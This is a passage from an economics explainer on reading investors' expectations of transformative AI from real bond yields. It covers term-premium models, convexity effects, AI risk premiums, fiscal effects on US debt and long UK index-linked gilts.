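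The results differ greatly from those of an otherwise similar model with a fixed mean. The nominal forward rate for years five to ten fell by nearly 10 percentage points between 1980–82 and 2015–17. The fixed-mean model attributes 75% of this fall to the term premium, while the two shifting-mean versions attribute 35% and 37%. Their estimates of how far investors' rate expectations fell therefore differ from the fixed-mean model's by about four percentage points, even though all three use the same bond prices.

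The shifting-mean model has done better than the fixed-mean model in forecasting tests. For successive dates from 1976 onward, Bauer and Rudebusch estimated the models on data up to that date and forecast the ten-year yield. Ten years ahead, the shifting-mean model's errors were about 40% smaller than the fixed-mean model's. It also generally beat the random walk and the long-range forecasts in the Blue Chip survey. But the test period contains only a few non-overlapping ten-year spans, and most of it falls within a single long decline in rates, when a model that lets the mean drift down would be expected to do well.

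The method also requires an estimate of the trend, and the results depend on which estimate is used. Bauer and Rudebusch found that the term premium accounted for 35% of the variance of long-term forward rates. Crump and colleagues took the trend from surveys of forecasters, which gave a steadier trend and raised the term premium's share to between 53% and 56%. Bauer and Rudebusch also report large uncertainty around the trend they infer from yields. A shifting mean is probably closer to the truth than a fixed one, but the uncertainty is then about where the trend is today instead of about persistence.

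### How wide are the confidence bands?

Many published decompositions give a single line for expected rates with no band around it. The bands that economists have calculated are wide.

Duffee estimated how much of the variance of quarterly surprises in the ten-year nominal yield comes from news about expected real short rates. His best estimate was 19%, but the 95% confidence band runs from 3% to 90%, so the data are consistent with such news explaining anywhere from almost none of the variance to almost all of it.

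Bauer and colleagues tested how well the model recovers the short rate that investors expect four years ahead, using their artificial data sets, where the true expectation is known. The typical error was 1.4 percentage points without bias correction and 1.2 with it, close to the one-point error in a similar 2019 test by Christensen and Rudebusch.

If such errors are roughly normal, a typical error of one point means a 95% band of about two points on either side, so an effect of one or two points could not be distinguished from noise. Under the one-line formula, growth of 5% would add three points, which is just large enough to distinguish.

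Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels, because a mistake about the long-run mean affects both dates and cancels out. That helps explain how a one-point rise in r-star can be statistically significant when the level is uncertain by at least as much. But a mistake about persistence doesn't cancel out, because it makes every estimated change too large or too small by the same proportion.

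All of these bands apply to horizons of ten years or less. Each calculation also assumes that the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain, which makes the bands too narrow.

### What if the event has never happened?

The Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. In the later years, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, probably because investors thought Mexico might devalue, which it did in 1976. A statistician with data only up to that summer, before the devaluation, would instead have concluded that investors earned a steady premium for holding pesos. Economists now use "peso problem" for any case in which prices reflect an event that is missing from the data.

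Transformative AI could cause a peso problem in the bond market. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that the real short rate will be 10% in the 2040s and an 80% chance that it will be 2%. The expected rate is then 3.6%, and so is the forward rate if we ignore the term premium and the convexity effect. A model estimated on the past thirty years might have a long-run mean of 2%. It would then estimate an expected short rate of about 2% for the 2040s and a term premium of 1.6 points, even though those 1.6 points come entirely from investors' expectations about AI.

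Better statistics can't fix this. Bias correction makes rates return to their past average more slowly, but they still return to it. The confidence bands don't account for the problem either, because the artificial histories come from the same kind of model and none of them contains a jump to 10%. Investors' actual returns would also mislead, because holders of long-term bonds collect the extra 1.6 points as long as AI doesn't transform the economy, which seems to confirm that those points were a premium.

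A low estimate of r-star may only mean that the model could not have produced a high one. This is the most serious objection to using these estimates to test whether investors expect transformative AI. Economists have three partial remedies.

**Surveys.** Forecasters can predict that AI will raise interest rates regardless of what happened in the past thirty years, so the one-point rise in the Blue Chip measure deserves some weight for the early 2030s. But these forecasts extend only about ten years ahead, and forecasters may disagree with bond traders. They may also report the outcome they think most likely instead of a probability-weighted average. In the example above, the most likely rate is 2%, so a forecaster who fully agreed with investors about AI could still answer 2%.

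A model with a moving trend doesn't force rates back to their average since the 1990s, so its estimated trend could gradually rise if investors came to expect permanently higher real rates from now on. The model works much less well when investors expect the change at a later date. Suppose they expect real rates of 2% until 2040 and 10% afterwards. The trend is then 10%, but a model in which rates return quickly to trend would forecast rates close to 10% within a few years. That forecast would be inconsistent with the yields on bonds that mature before 2040. The model would fit the data better with a trend near 2%, and would again attribute the extra yield on longer bonds to the term premium.

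A raw forward rate is useful alongside the model estimates because it still contains all of investors' expectations. The 5y5y TIPS forward rate rose by about 2.0 percentage points between January 2020 and September 2025. If premiums did not change, expected real short rates rose by about the same amount. The lowest of the four model estimates of that rise is 0.3 points. If growth were the only cause, the one-line formula with σ at 1 implies that expected annual growth rose by between 0.3 and 2.0 points.

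Raw forward rates are most useful for rebutting extreme claims, such as that investors are confident of 30% growth, because no plausible premium could hide so large an effect. They are less useful for detecting a milder boom, since a higher term premium or a lower convenience value would raise them just as optimism about AI would. They also don't set an upper limit on expected rates, because the convexity effect holds forward rates down.

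## How does uncertainty about AI push forward rates away from expected rates?

Even if TIPS traded as easily as cash, forward rates would still differ from expected short rates because of the convexity effect and the real term premium. Both depend on how uncertain investors are about future rates, so uncertainty about AI can distort the forward rates that economists would use to measure investors' expectations about AI.

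### Why uncertainty lowers distant forwards

Because bond prices average discount factors, high-rate paths count for little in them, and for less as the bond gets longer. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, writes the resulting forward rate as a weighted average:

**forward rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with wⱼ = pⱼdⱼ / (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …)**

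Here rⱼ is the short rate in scenario j at the date in question, pⱼ is the scenario's probability, and dⱼ is today's value of a dollar paid at that date if the scenario comes true. The expected short rate weights the scenarios by probability alone. The forward rate also multiplies each weight by dⱼ, which shifts weight toward low-rate scenarios, and at a distant enough date the scenario with the lowest rate has nearly all the weight. Weitzman was studying how to discount climate damage centuries ahead, but the same formula prices bonds if investors demand no risk premium.

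Even without AI, convexity can push forward rates well below expected short rates. Suppose the short rate follows a random walk with a typical yearly change, σ, of 0.5 percentage points. In the bond-pricing recursion, convexity lowers the forward rate T years ahead by ½B²σ², where B is the percentage fall in a T-year bond's price when the short rate rises by one point. In a random walk the rise is permanent and lowers the bond's price by one percent for each of the T years, so B equals T and the effect is σ²T²/2. With σ at 0.005 and T at 30, that is 0.000025 × 900 / 2 = 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points. If investors expected a short rate of 3% in thirty years, the forward rate would be about 1.9%.

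Mean reversion shrinks the effect because a rise in the short rate fades over time, so it lowers a long bond's price by less. With a yearly persistence of φ, B is (1 − φᵀ)/(1 − φ), which levels off as T grows. If φ is 0.95, B never exceeds 20, however long the bond.

| Yearly persistence | Convexity effect after 10 years (points) | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
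| 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 3.13 |

So the size of the effect depends on persistence, which we can barely estimate from thirty years of TIPS data. *Discounting the distant future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2023) shows that short-rate processes with the same average and the same spread around it can have very different long-run forward rates if their persistence differs.

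Even a small positive term premium can offset the downward effect of uncertainty on forward rates. In the model that Farmer and colleagues use, with persistence near 0.95 and the same yearly shocks, the two cancel at distant horizons if investors earn 0.05 points of extra return per point of volatility. Geanakoplos (2013), in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future*, proves that without the premium, the long-run rate is always below the average short rate. When fitted to historical data for 14 countries, the model without the premium gives a negative long-run rate in five.

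Pannell Discussions' *328. Weitzman discounting* (2019) says that ordinary uncertainty about discount rates has important effects only beyond 50 or 100 years, so convexity would matter little for a thirty-year bond. But Weitzman points out that even if rates return to a mean, nobody knows what the mean will be, partly because of new technology, and that this uncertainty doesn't fade. Rates in AI scenarios can also differ by ten percentage points or more, which makes the effect important even at the maturities of bonds that trade today.

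### A possible jump in ten years

Suppose the real short rate is 2% and investors demand no risk premium. In year 10, there is a 20% chance that AI takes off and the rate jumps to 12% for good. Otherwise, it stays at 2% forever. From year 10 onward, the expected short rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

A dollar due in year 20 is worth e^(−0.40), or 67 cents, today if AI doesn't take off. If AI does take off, ten years at 2% and ten at 12% reduce its value to e^(−1.40), or 25 cents. Weighted by probability, these values contribute 53.6 cents and 4.9 cents to the price. The takeoff scenario therefore accounts for 8.4% of the bond's value, and the forward rate is 0.916 × 2 + 0.084 × 12 = 2.8%.

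The weight on the takeoff scenario s years after the possible jump is 0.2e^(−0.1s) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1s)), because its discount factor shrinks ten percentage points a year faster than the other scenario's.

| Years ahead | Expected short rate | Weight on the 12% scenario | Forward rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 4% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 4% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 4% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

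The forward curve jumps in year 10 and then falls back to its starting level, even though investors expect the same 4% rate in every later year. An economist who read the curve as a forecast would wrongly conclude that investors expected a boom that fades within a generation.

The forward rate averages 3.4% over years 10 to 20, 2.5% over years 20 to 30 and 2.2% over years 30 to 40. Ten-year averages are about as fine as the TIPS curve can measure. The effect of AI is therefore easiest to detect in forward rates for the years just after investors think it might arrive.

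A more explosive boom can raise the expected short rate but lower the forward rate. If the rate after takeoff is 32% instead of 12%, the expected short rate doubles to 8%, but the forward rate at year 20 falls from 2.8% to 2.4%. The average forward rate for years 10 to 20 rises only from 3.4% to 4.1%.

### When nobody knows the date

Investors are unlikely to think that AI will take off in year 10 or never. Suppose instead that takeoff has the same probability h in every year, given that it hasn't happened yet, and that the short rate then goes from 2% to 12% for good. Adding up the discount factors for every possible arrival date gives

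**forward rate at year t = 2% + gh(e^(−ht) − e^(−gt)) / (ge^(−ht) − he^(−gt))**

where g is the size of the jump, here 0.10. As t grows, the term that shrinks faster stops mattering. If h is below g, that is e^(−gt), and the forward rate tends to 2% + h.

The size of the jump has dropped out. In the distant future, nearly all of a bond's value comes from the paths on which takeoff hasn't happened or happened only recently. Each year a fraction h of the remaining paths take off, and dollars on those paths soon become almost worthless today. The value of a distant dollar thus falls by 2% a year from ordinary discounting and by another h from takeoff. With h at 3% a year:

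| Years ahead | Expected rate if takeoff brings 12% | Forward rate | Expected rate if takeoff brings 32% | Forward rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 4.7% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 25.3% | 5.0% |

Thirty years out, the two expected rates differ by twelve percentage points, but the two forward rates differ by less than a third of a point. A distant forward rate can show how likely investors think takeoff is in any given year, but it reveals almost nothing about what they expect after takeoff.

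If h exceeds the ten-point jump, the forward rate instead tends to 12%, because takeoff is so likely that the paths on which it has already happened account for most of the bond's value. With h at 20%, the forward rate is already 9.7% in year 10. The convexity effect therefore can't reconcile low forward rates with the claim that investors are confident of a takeoff soon, because it offsets a much smaller share of the expected rise in rates when a boom is near and probable than when it is distant and unlikely.

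If human extinction voids every bond and has probability h each year from now on, the chance that a dollar due in year t is paid is e^(−ht). The forward rate is then 2% + h at every horizon. If h were 3%, even a one-year loan would have to pay 5%, because the lender might die before being repaid. A growth takeoff with the same h adds almost nothing to a one-year rate, but its effect builds up over decades, so we can tell the two apart at the short end of the curve but not at the far end. Andrews and Farboodi add that a post-scarcity economy might have the same effect as extinction, since an extra dollar would be worth nothing to people who could already consume whatever they liked.

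All of this assumes investors know h. Suppose they think it equally likely that the yearly extinction risk is 6% or zero. The average risk is still 3%, but the forward rate is 4.1% at year 10 and 2.9% at year 30 instead of 5% throughout, because most of a long bond's value comes from the case with zero risk. Doubt about whether transformative AI is possible therefore lowers distant forward rates toward what they would be without such AI.

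### Does good AI news help or hurt bondholders?

The analysis so far has assumed that investors require no compensation for risk. If they do require it, the AI-related term premium, like the inflation risk premium, is positive only if bonds tend to do badly when their holders are already worse off. Its sign therefore depends on whether long real bonds gain or lose value when AI progress speeds up, and on whether that progress makes bondholders richer or poorer.

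| | AI progress makes bondholders richer | AI progress makes bondholders poorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real rates rise, so long bonds lose value | Negative premium: bonds insure against disappointing AI | Positive premium: bonds add to the loss |
| Real rates fall, so long bonds gain value | Positive premium: bonds do badly when AI disappoints | Negative premium: bonds insure against AI |

The premium can be as large as the convexity effect. In the earlier example, the short rate has a 20% chance of jumping to 12% in year 10. If takeoff makes bondholders so much richer that an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as it would be without takeoff, they price bonds as if that chance were 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%. The forward rate at year 10 is then 3.1% instead of 4.0%, a premium of −0.9 points. If bondholders instead lose their jobs in a takeoff and an extra dollar is worth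 twice as much to them, they price bonds as if the chance were 33%, and the forward rate is 5.3%.

If bondholders share in the gains from AI, the argument from low rates falls in the top left cell of the table. The premium is then negative, so it and the convexity effect both push forward rates below expected short rates.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a model to infer the chance of an AI boom from investment data. That chance implies expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk around it. The riskless rate rises by only about half a percentage point, whereas the one-line formula would add about five points for a move from 2% growth to 7%. Precautionary saving probably accounts for much of the difference. It lowers the real short rate itself, so correcting forward rates would not add those points back.

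Other models put rates in the bottom row. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, the riskless rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on stocks rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in such an economy may shift wealth to owners of risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may consume less. Bonds would then gain value when their holders lost income, which implies a negative premium.

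Andrews and Farboodi also describe a savings-glut argument by Ricardo Caballero. AI enriches wealthy households, who save much of the gain, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. Bonds then do well when bondholders do, so the premium should be positive.

None of these papers establishes which cell of the table the economy is in, and the economy may move between cells. A worker with a pension and a wealthy owner of AI stocks could hold the same TIPS but belong in different columns. Anyone who assumes the sign of the correction to the forward rate is therefore partly guessing who gains from AI.

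### Could AI make US debt safer?

Bonds might gain on good AI news for another reason. Treasury yields have tended to fall around the release of major AI models, and Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that this could be a sign of optimism about growth. They start from the premise that government debt is worth what future primary surpluses (tax revenue minus all spending except interest) can repay. Faster growth raises revenue a lot and spending only a little, so it increases those surpluses.

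The sensitivities come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces budget projections for the US Congress. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion. Progressive income tax makes revenue grow about 7% faster than GDP. Social Security ties new pensions to wages but existing ones to prices, so its costs respond slowly to growth. In the calculation, Medicare, Medicaid and annually approved spending don't respond to growth at all.

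Kung and colleagues then value the debt in four steps:

1. Start from the CBO's thirty-year budget projection and change the growth rate.
2. Discount each year's surplus at the Treasury yield plus 2.6 points, because surpluses shrink in recessions.
3. Let real interest rates rise one-for-one with growth in the long run.
4. Choose the value of all surpluses after 2055 so that the total matches the debt's actual market value of $32.1 trillion.

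In the baseline, surpluses over the next thirty years are worth −$12.5 trillion, and those after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the thirty-year figure to −$11.2 trillion but leaves the later one almost unchanged, because higher discount rates cancel the gain. This raises the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If the price of the debt rises by about 6% for each percentage point that yields fall, the increase corresponds to a fall of about 70 basis points, the figure Kung and colleagues give for nominal yields. Elsewhere they put the same effect at 101 basis points, so the estimate is rough at best.

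With an extra half a percentage point of growth, the debt is worth $6.5 trillion more, and federal debt reaches about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. Uncertainty about growth also raises the debt's value, because revenue rises more than proportionally with GDP. If growth is equally likely to be half a point higher or lower, the debt is worth about $0.7 trillion more, even though expected growth is the same.

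If this is right, it reverses the AI test. Extra growth of 0.1 percentage points raises expected real short rates by 0.1 points in the long run but lowers Treasury yields by several times as much. Anyone who read the drop in yields as a drop in expected short rates would get the sign wrong.

The effect on TIPS yields should be smaller, though. Kung and colleagues attribute 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to a higher convenience value. Lower expected inflation doesn't reduce TIPS yields, and part of the term premium on nominal bonds compensates investors for inflation risk. So at most about 60% of the effect can carry over to real yields, or about 40 basis points if the total is 70.

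Good fiscal news can also lower real yields only by shrinking the premiums already in them, because a TIPS holder is owed a fixed real amount and the Treasury won't pay more than that however large its surpluses become. The same conversion that turns $1.3 trillion into 70 basis points would turn $6.5 trillion into about 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire ten-year TIPS yield of late 2026. For real yields, the calculation therefore can't extend to the large growth effects that make AI transformative. Holders of nominal bonds could gain more, since lower inflation raises the real value of their payments.

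The valuation method comes from Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2022), who point to another limit in *Measuring US Fiscal Capacity Using Discounted Cash Flow Analysis*. Surpluses lie much further in the future than the payments on existing debt, so a rise in real rates lowers the value of the surpluses by more. The gain from 0.1 points of extra growth would be $2.5 trillion if rates did not change, but the assumed rise in rates halves it. If AI raises real rates by more than it raises growth, the gain would be even smaller.

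The most doubtful step is the assumption that Congress would save the money. Kung and colleagues concede that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth outside farming and government, and find that debt after thirty years is lower by 39% of GDP. Spending that grows more slowly than GDP accounts for 30 of those points, the fall in existing debt relative to GDP, net of higher interest rates, for 7, and extra revenue for only 2. But most types of spending, apart from Social Security and the big health programs, have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If voters want spending on schools and defense to keep pace with the economy, the improvement may be "partly illusory".

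AI may also have fiscal costs. According to *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, fewer people in work, a shift from wages to lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and an arms race could offset more than half of that reduction. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported that the Budget Lab at Yale found debt levels off relative to GDP only in its most optimistic scenario, with strong growth and no mass unemployment.

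Growth could even make the budget worse. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) describes the classic case, in which AI raises the productivity of private firms but not of teachers and nurses, and people want more public services as they get richer. Those services then take up a growing share of the economy.

The market evidence is mixed on whether AI news makes the US government less likely to default. If it does, insurance against a default should get cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price around model releases. The yield gap between corporate bonds and Treasuries might also widen, since the government would become safer relative to companies. The gap didn't widen, although AI can also change how risky the companies are.

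Lustig answers the point about default insurance with earlier work, in which he and his co-authors found that news about deficits moves yields through inflation expectations, term premiums and convenience value, and has no systematic effect on the price of default insurance. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond investor PIMCO, gives him some support. It uses the Federal Reserve staff's model and attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to lower term premiums. But such a model may count a change in expectations of distant rates as a change in the term premium.

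The fiscal argument could plausibly explain small declines in real yields after good AI news. But the premiums that could shrink are much smaller than the rise in rates that a boom should bring, so their decline is unlikely to hide an expected boom.

### Would the bonds pay in an extreme scenario?

The two AI examples that involve growth assume that the US government pays in full. Investors who take extreme scenarios seriously have to ask whether it would, and what the money would be worth to them. If an event has a yearly probability of h, its effect on the real rate is

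**change in rate = h × [1 − m × (1 − L)]**

Here L is the share of the payment that bondholders lose, and m is the value of an extra dollar after the event relative to before it. The table assumes that h is 1% a year and that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them (σ = 2 in the one-line formula).

| Event | m | L | Change in real rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
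| Extinction | 0 | 100% | +1.0 |
| Post-scarcity | 0 | 0% | +1.0 |
| Consumption doubles at once | ¼ | 0% | +0.75 |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay in full | 4 | 0% | −3.0 |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay half | 4 | 50% | −1.0 |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay a quarter | 4 | 75% | 0 |
| Consumption halves, bonds pay nothing | 4 | 100% | +1.0 |

The risk of a catastrophe that people survive usually lowers real rates, because survivors would badly need whatever their bonds still paid. In this example, the bonds would have to lose more than three-quarters of their value before the risk raised rates. Chow and colleagues argue that existential risk raises real rates, and the formula gives the same result for extinction, but fear of AI in general need not raise them. An investor who thinks extinction and a survivable disaster are equally likely, at 1% a year each, would accept a real rate two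 points lower than one who worries about neither, as long as the government kept paying.

Governments can also impose losses on bondholders without defaulting. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve held long-term Treasury yields at 2.5%. Lustig recounts that inflation reached 14% in 1947 and that bondholders had lost about a third of their real wealth by the end of the period. Default insurance would have paid them nothing. TIPS would have protected them but did not yet exist. To avoid paying its indexed debt in full, a government would have to default openly, tax the payments or tamper with the price index. TIPS therefore carry fewer non-payment risks than nominal bonds, though no market price shows how much investors worry about the remaining ones.

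Breakeven inflation, the difference between nominal and TIPS yields, helps distinguish between AI scenarios. Andrews and Farboodi show that a higher chance of extinction or post-scarcity lowers the prices of a nominal bond and a TIPS of the same maturity by the same proportion, because a dollar from either would be worthless, so breakeven inflation doesn't change. If investors instead expected the government to inflate its debt away after an AI shock, breakeven inflation would rise.

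## What can bonds that mature beyond thirty years reveal?

The newest thirty-year TIPS matures in February 2056, so US indexed bonds contain no information about real rates after that. Anyone who expects transformative AI in the 2060s, or wants to know how long investors think a boom would last, needs longer bonds. A few governments sell them, but the natural buyers are pension funds and insurers, whose reasons for buying have little to do with forecasting.

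### What trades beyond thirty years

Britain has the main market for indexed bonds that mature beyond thirty years. The UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review April – June 2026* (2026) lists every gilt, or UK government bond, outstanding on 30 June. Five indexed gilts mature after 2056, and they make up 12% of indexed gilts by value.

| Instrument | Issues due after 2056 | Amount outstanding | Decades it could inform |
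| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIPS | None | None | Up to early 2056 |
| Index-linked gilts | 5 (2058, 2062, 2065, 2068, 2073) | £80.7 billion, including inflation to date | 2060s, and the start of the 2070s |
| Conventional gilts | 8 (2057 to 2073) | £180.3 billion | The same, but with inflation included |
| Austrian century bonds | 2 (2117, 2120) | €11–12 billion | In principle, up to 2120 |
| Euro interest-rate swaps | Quotes at 40 and 50 years | No figure by maturity | Up to 2076, with inflation included |
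| UK inflation swaps | Quotes up to 50 years | No figure by maturity | Up to 2076, for inflation only |

The market value of the longest indexed gilts is much smaller than these figures. The 2073 gilt pays a coupon of only ⅛%, so at a real yield of 1.5% its £7.2 billion of principal is worth about £3.9 billion. It is also the only indexed gilt that matures after 2068, so one odd price could distort any estimate for the early 2070s.

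Indexed gilts also trade less than other gilts. In the year to March 2026, dealers traded £1.55 trillion of them, compared with £4.82 trillion of conventional gilts with roughly seven to fifteen years left (DMO, 2026). Yet the stock of indexed gilts was larger, at about £690 billion against £520 billion. Turnover in conventional gilts with more than fifteen years left fell by 7.9% to £1.82 trillion. The DMO charts conventional turnover in narrow bands up to 45 years and beyond, but it groups indexed gilts into short, medium and long, so it gives no separate figure for those with more than thirty years left.

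In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever the short rate turns out to be. Subtracting the inflation swap rate from that fixed rate gives a real rate without using any bond. If the fifty-year interest-rate swap is at 3% and the fifty-year inflation swap is at 2.2%, the real rate is 0.8%. A question submitted in May to EIOPA (2026), the European insurance regulator, lists euro interest-rate swap rates at 25, 30, 40 and 50 years. But quotes don't show trading volume, and the standard international statistics group together all interest-rate swaps with more than five years left.

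Several other governments, including those of France, Italy, Spain and Belgium, have sold fifty-year nominal bonds. Mexico and Argentina have sold century bonds in foreign currencies, and Argentina restructured its bond three years after selling it. Austria's century bonds are the best known in Europe. TradingView's *Government of Austria 2.1% 20-SEP-2117* lists €6.0 billion outstanding for the first, which matures in 2117. For the second, which matures in 2120, TradingView's *Government of Austria 0.85% 30-JUN-2120* lists €5.8 billion and Cbonds' *Austria Bonds, AGB 0.85% 30jun2120, EUR* lists €5.15 billion.

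Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an Austrian century bond yielded less than 3%, even though its yield included compensation for inflation. Data vendors have more recently reported yields of 3.1% to 3.7%. But most of a century bond's value comes from payments due in the next few decades. Cbonds lists the 2120 bond at about €32 per €100 of principal, a yield of 3.1%. At that yield, the coupons due in the next thirty years are worth about €16, or half the price, and the €100 due in 2120 is worth less than €6. The price would hardly change even if the real short rate in the 2090s doubled.

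### A two-point drop in the 2050s

At the end of March 2026, real gilt yields were 1.50% at ten years, 2.16% at thirty and 1.51% at fifty, according to the DMO. The usual forward-rate formula gives a real rate of about 2.5% for years 10 to 30 and 0.5% for years 30 to 50. Nominal gilts show a similar pattern, with forward rates of 6.1% and 3.7%.

If the real curve were purely a forecast, investors would be expecting British real rates to drop by two percentage points in the mid-2050s and stay low for twenty years. No familiar theory about growth, ageing or AI predicts this path. Convexity could explain anywhere from almost none of the drop to most of it, depending on how persistent changes in the short rate are.

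Demand from pension funds could explain the rest. If it lowered the fifty-year yield by 0.8 points without affecting the thirty-year yield, it would account for the whole drop, because the formula multiplies a distortion in the fifty-year yield by 50/20.

### Buyers who need a particular maturity

A defined benefit pension scheme promises a pension based on salary and years of service. In Britain, the pension usually rises with inflation, up to a limit. A scheme with members in their thirties therefore owes inflation-linked payments into the 2070s, and long indexed gilts are the closest match. If real yields fall, the promised pensions and the gilts both rise in value. An insurer that has sold annuities is in much the same position.

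HM Treasury's *Debt Management Report 2026-27* (2026) attributes the size of Britain's indexed market largely to this demand. The share of government debt that is indexed is about twice as high in Britain as in the next-highest G7 country.

The economists Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila developed the standard model of how such buyers affect yields, known as the preferred-habitat model. Some investors want a particular maturity and don't readily switch to another. Arbitrageurs, such as hedge funds and bank trading desks, will buy or sell any maturity, but they dislike risk. When pension funds push up the price of fifty-year bonds, arbitrageurs sell those bonds and buy shorter ones. This keeps the yields of different maturities connected, but it exposes the arbitrageurs to losses if rates fall, so they stop before the distortion has gone. In the simplest version, where the short rate is the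 only risk,

**expected extra return on a bond = a × B × σ² × R**

Here, a is the arbitrageurs' risk aversion, B is how far the bond's price falls when the short rate rises by one point, σ is the typical yearly change in the short rate, and R is the total arbitrageurs would lose on all their bonds from a one-point rise.

Pension funds affect R, the extra return that arbitrageurs require for holding long bonds. Suppose arbitrageurs hold £100 billion of fifty-year bonds and require an extra 0.6 percentage points a year. If pension funds buy £75 billion of the bonds, arbitrageurs carry a quarter of the risk and the extra return falls to 0.15 points. If pension funds want £150 billion, arbitrageurs have to borrow £50 billion of bonds to sell to them, and the extra return is −0.3 points. Expected short rates are the same in all three cases.

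In this version, pension funds' demand for fifty-year bonds also lowers the extra return on every other bond, in proportion to B. If demand is unpredictable and arbitrageurs are very cautious, the effect is more concentrated around the maturity that pension funds want. That is worse for measurement because it distorts the fifty-year yield relative to the thirty-year one.

### Britain in 2004, 2021 and 2022

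The Pensions Act of 2004 put pressure on British pension schemes to close their deficits, while new accounting rules tied the reported deficits to long-term bond yields. Schemes responded by buying long gilts and using swaps that rise in value when long rates fall. In a 2010 paper on price pressure in government bond markets, Greenwood and Vayanos concluded that this demand had pushed long yields down.

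The DMO launched an indexed gilt due in 2055 in September 2005, with a coupon of 1¼%, close to its yield at the time. By January 2006 it yielded less than 0.5%. Investors are unlikely to have revised their forecasts for the next fifty years so sharply in four months. Long-term rates were then unusually low in many countries (Greenspan's "conundrum"), so pension demand may not explain the entire fall. But the fall was concentrated at the maturities that pension schemes were buying, which a worldwide decline in expected rates would not explain.

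The fifty-year gilt that Chow and colleagues cite as evidence against short AI timelines is a more extreme example. The DMO set out the terms of this gilt, which matures in 2073, in an offering circular of 23 November 2021. At a real yield of −2.4%, buyers paid about £3.60 for each £1 of inflation-adjusted principal. It is more plausible that pension schemes accepted a guaranteed real loss because the gilt matched the pensions they had promised than that investors expected real short rates to average −2.4% for half a century. At the fifty-year real yield of March 2026, the same claim was worth about 54 pence, so anyone who bought at launch and sold that month lost roughly 85% in real terms.

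The reverse happened in September 2022. Many pension schemes had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow against gilts to buy more of them. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt yields rose. Falling gilt prices forced the LDI funds to provide more collateral, so they sold gilts, which lowered prices further. The thirty-year nominal yield rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days.

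On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long conventional gilts a day, and the thirty-year yield fell by about one percentage point that day. The offer did not initially include indexed gilts. On 10 October the thirty-year real yield rose by about 0.6 percentage points, and the next day the Bank added indexed gilts to its purchases. It stopped on 14 October, after buying £19.3 billion of gilts, £7.2 billion of them indexed.

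The tax cuts may have changed what investors expected of British fiscal policy. But an offer of temporary purchases gave them almost no reason to revise their forecasts of real rates in the 2040s, so most of that day's one-point fall must have come from the end of forced selling. In the AI test, a one-point distortion of the thirty-year yield would look like an extra point of growth every year for thirty years.

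### Weaker demand and fewer long gilts

Most British defined benefit schemes no longer accept new members, so their remaining payments get closer every year and they need fewer very long bonds. Investors told HM Treasury in January 2026 that demand for long maturities had fallen, particularly from these schemes. Insurers and pension funds held 20.2% of all gilts by market value in the first quarter of 2026, down from 21.4% in the second quarter of 2025.

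The DMO has cut its sales of long gilts in response. Conventional gilts of more than fifteen years made up 30% of issuance in 2018–19, according to GlobalCapital's *UK DMO roundtable* (2026). Their share fell to about 11% in 2025–26, and the plan published in March set it at 9.1% for 2026–27, with another 12% of sales not yet assigned to any type of gilt. The longest indexed gilt the DMO sold between April and June 2026 matures in 2049. The DMO reported in August that investors who made recommendations for its October to December sales mainly asked for indexed gilts due in 2035, 2038 and 2049.

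Lower demand should raise the longest yields and lower supply should reduce them, so the net effect could be a rise or a fall. In the year to March 2026, the fifty-year nominal yield rose by 0.52 percentage points, but the fifty-year real yield rose by only 0.04. Higher expected real rates should have raised both by similar amounts. A change in the yield on a fifty-year gilt could therefore reflect the ageing of pension schemes, the schedule of gilt auctions or expectations about real rates in the 2060s, and the price alone doesn't show which.

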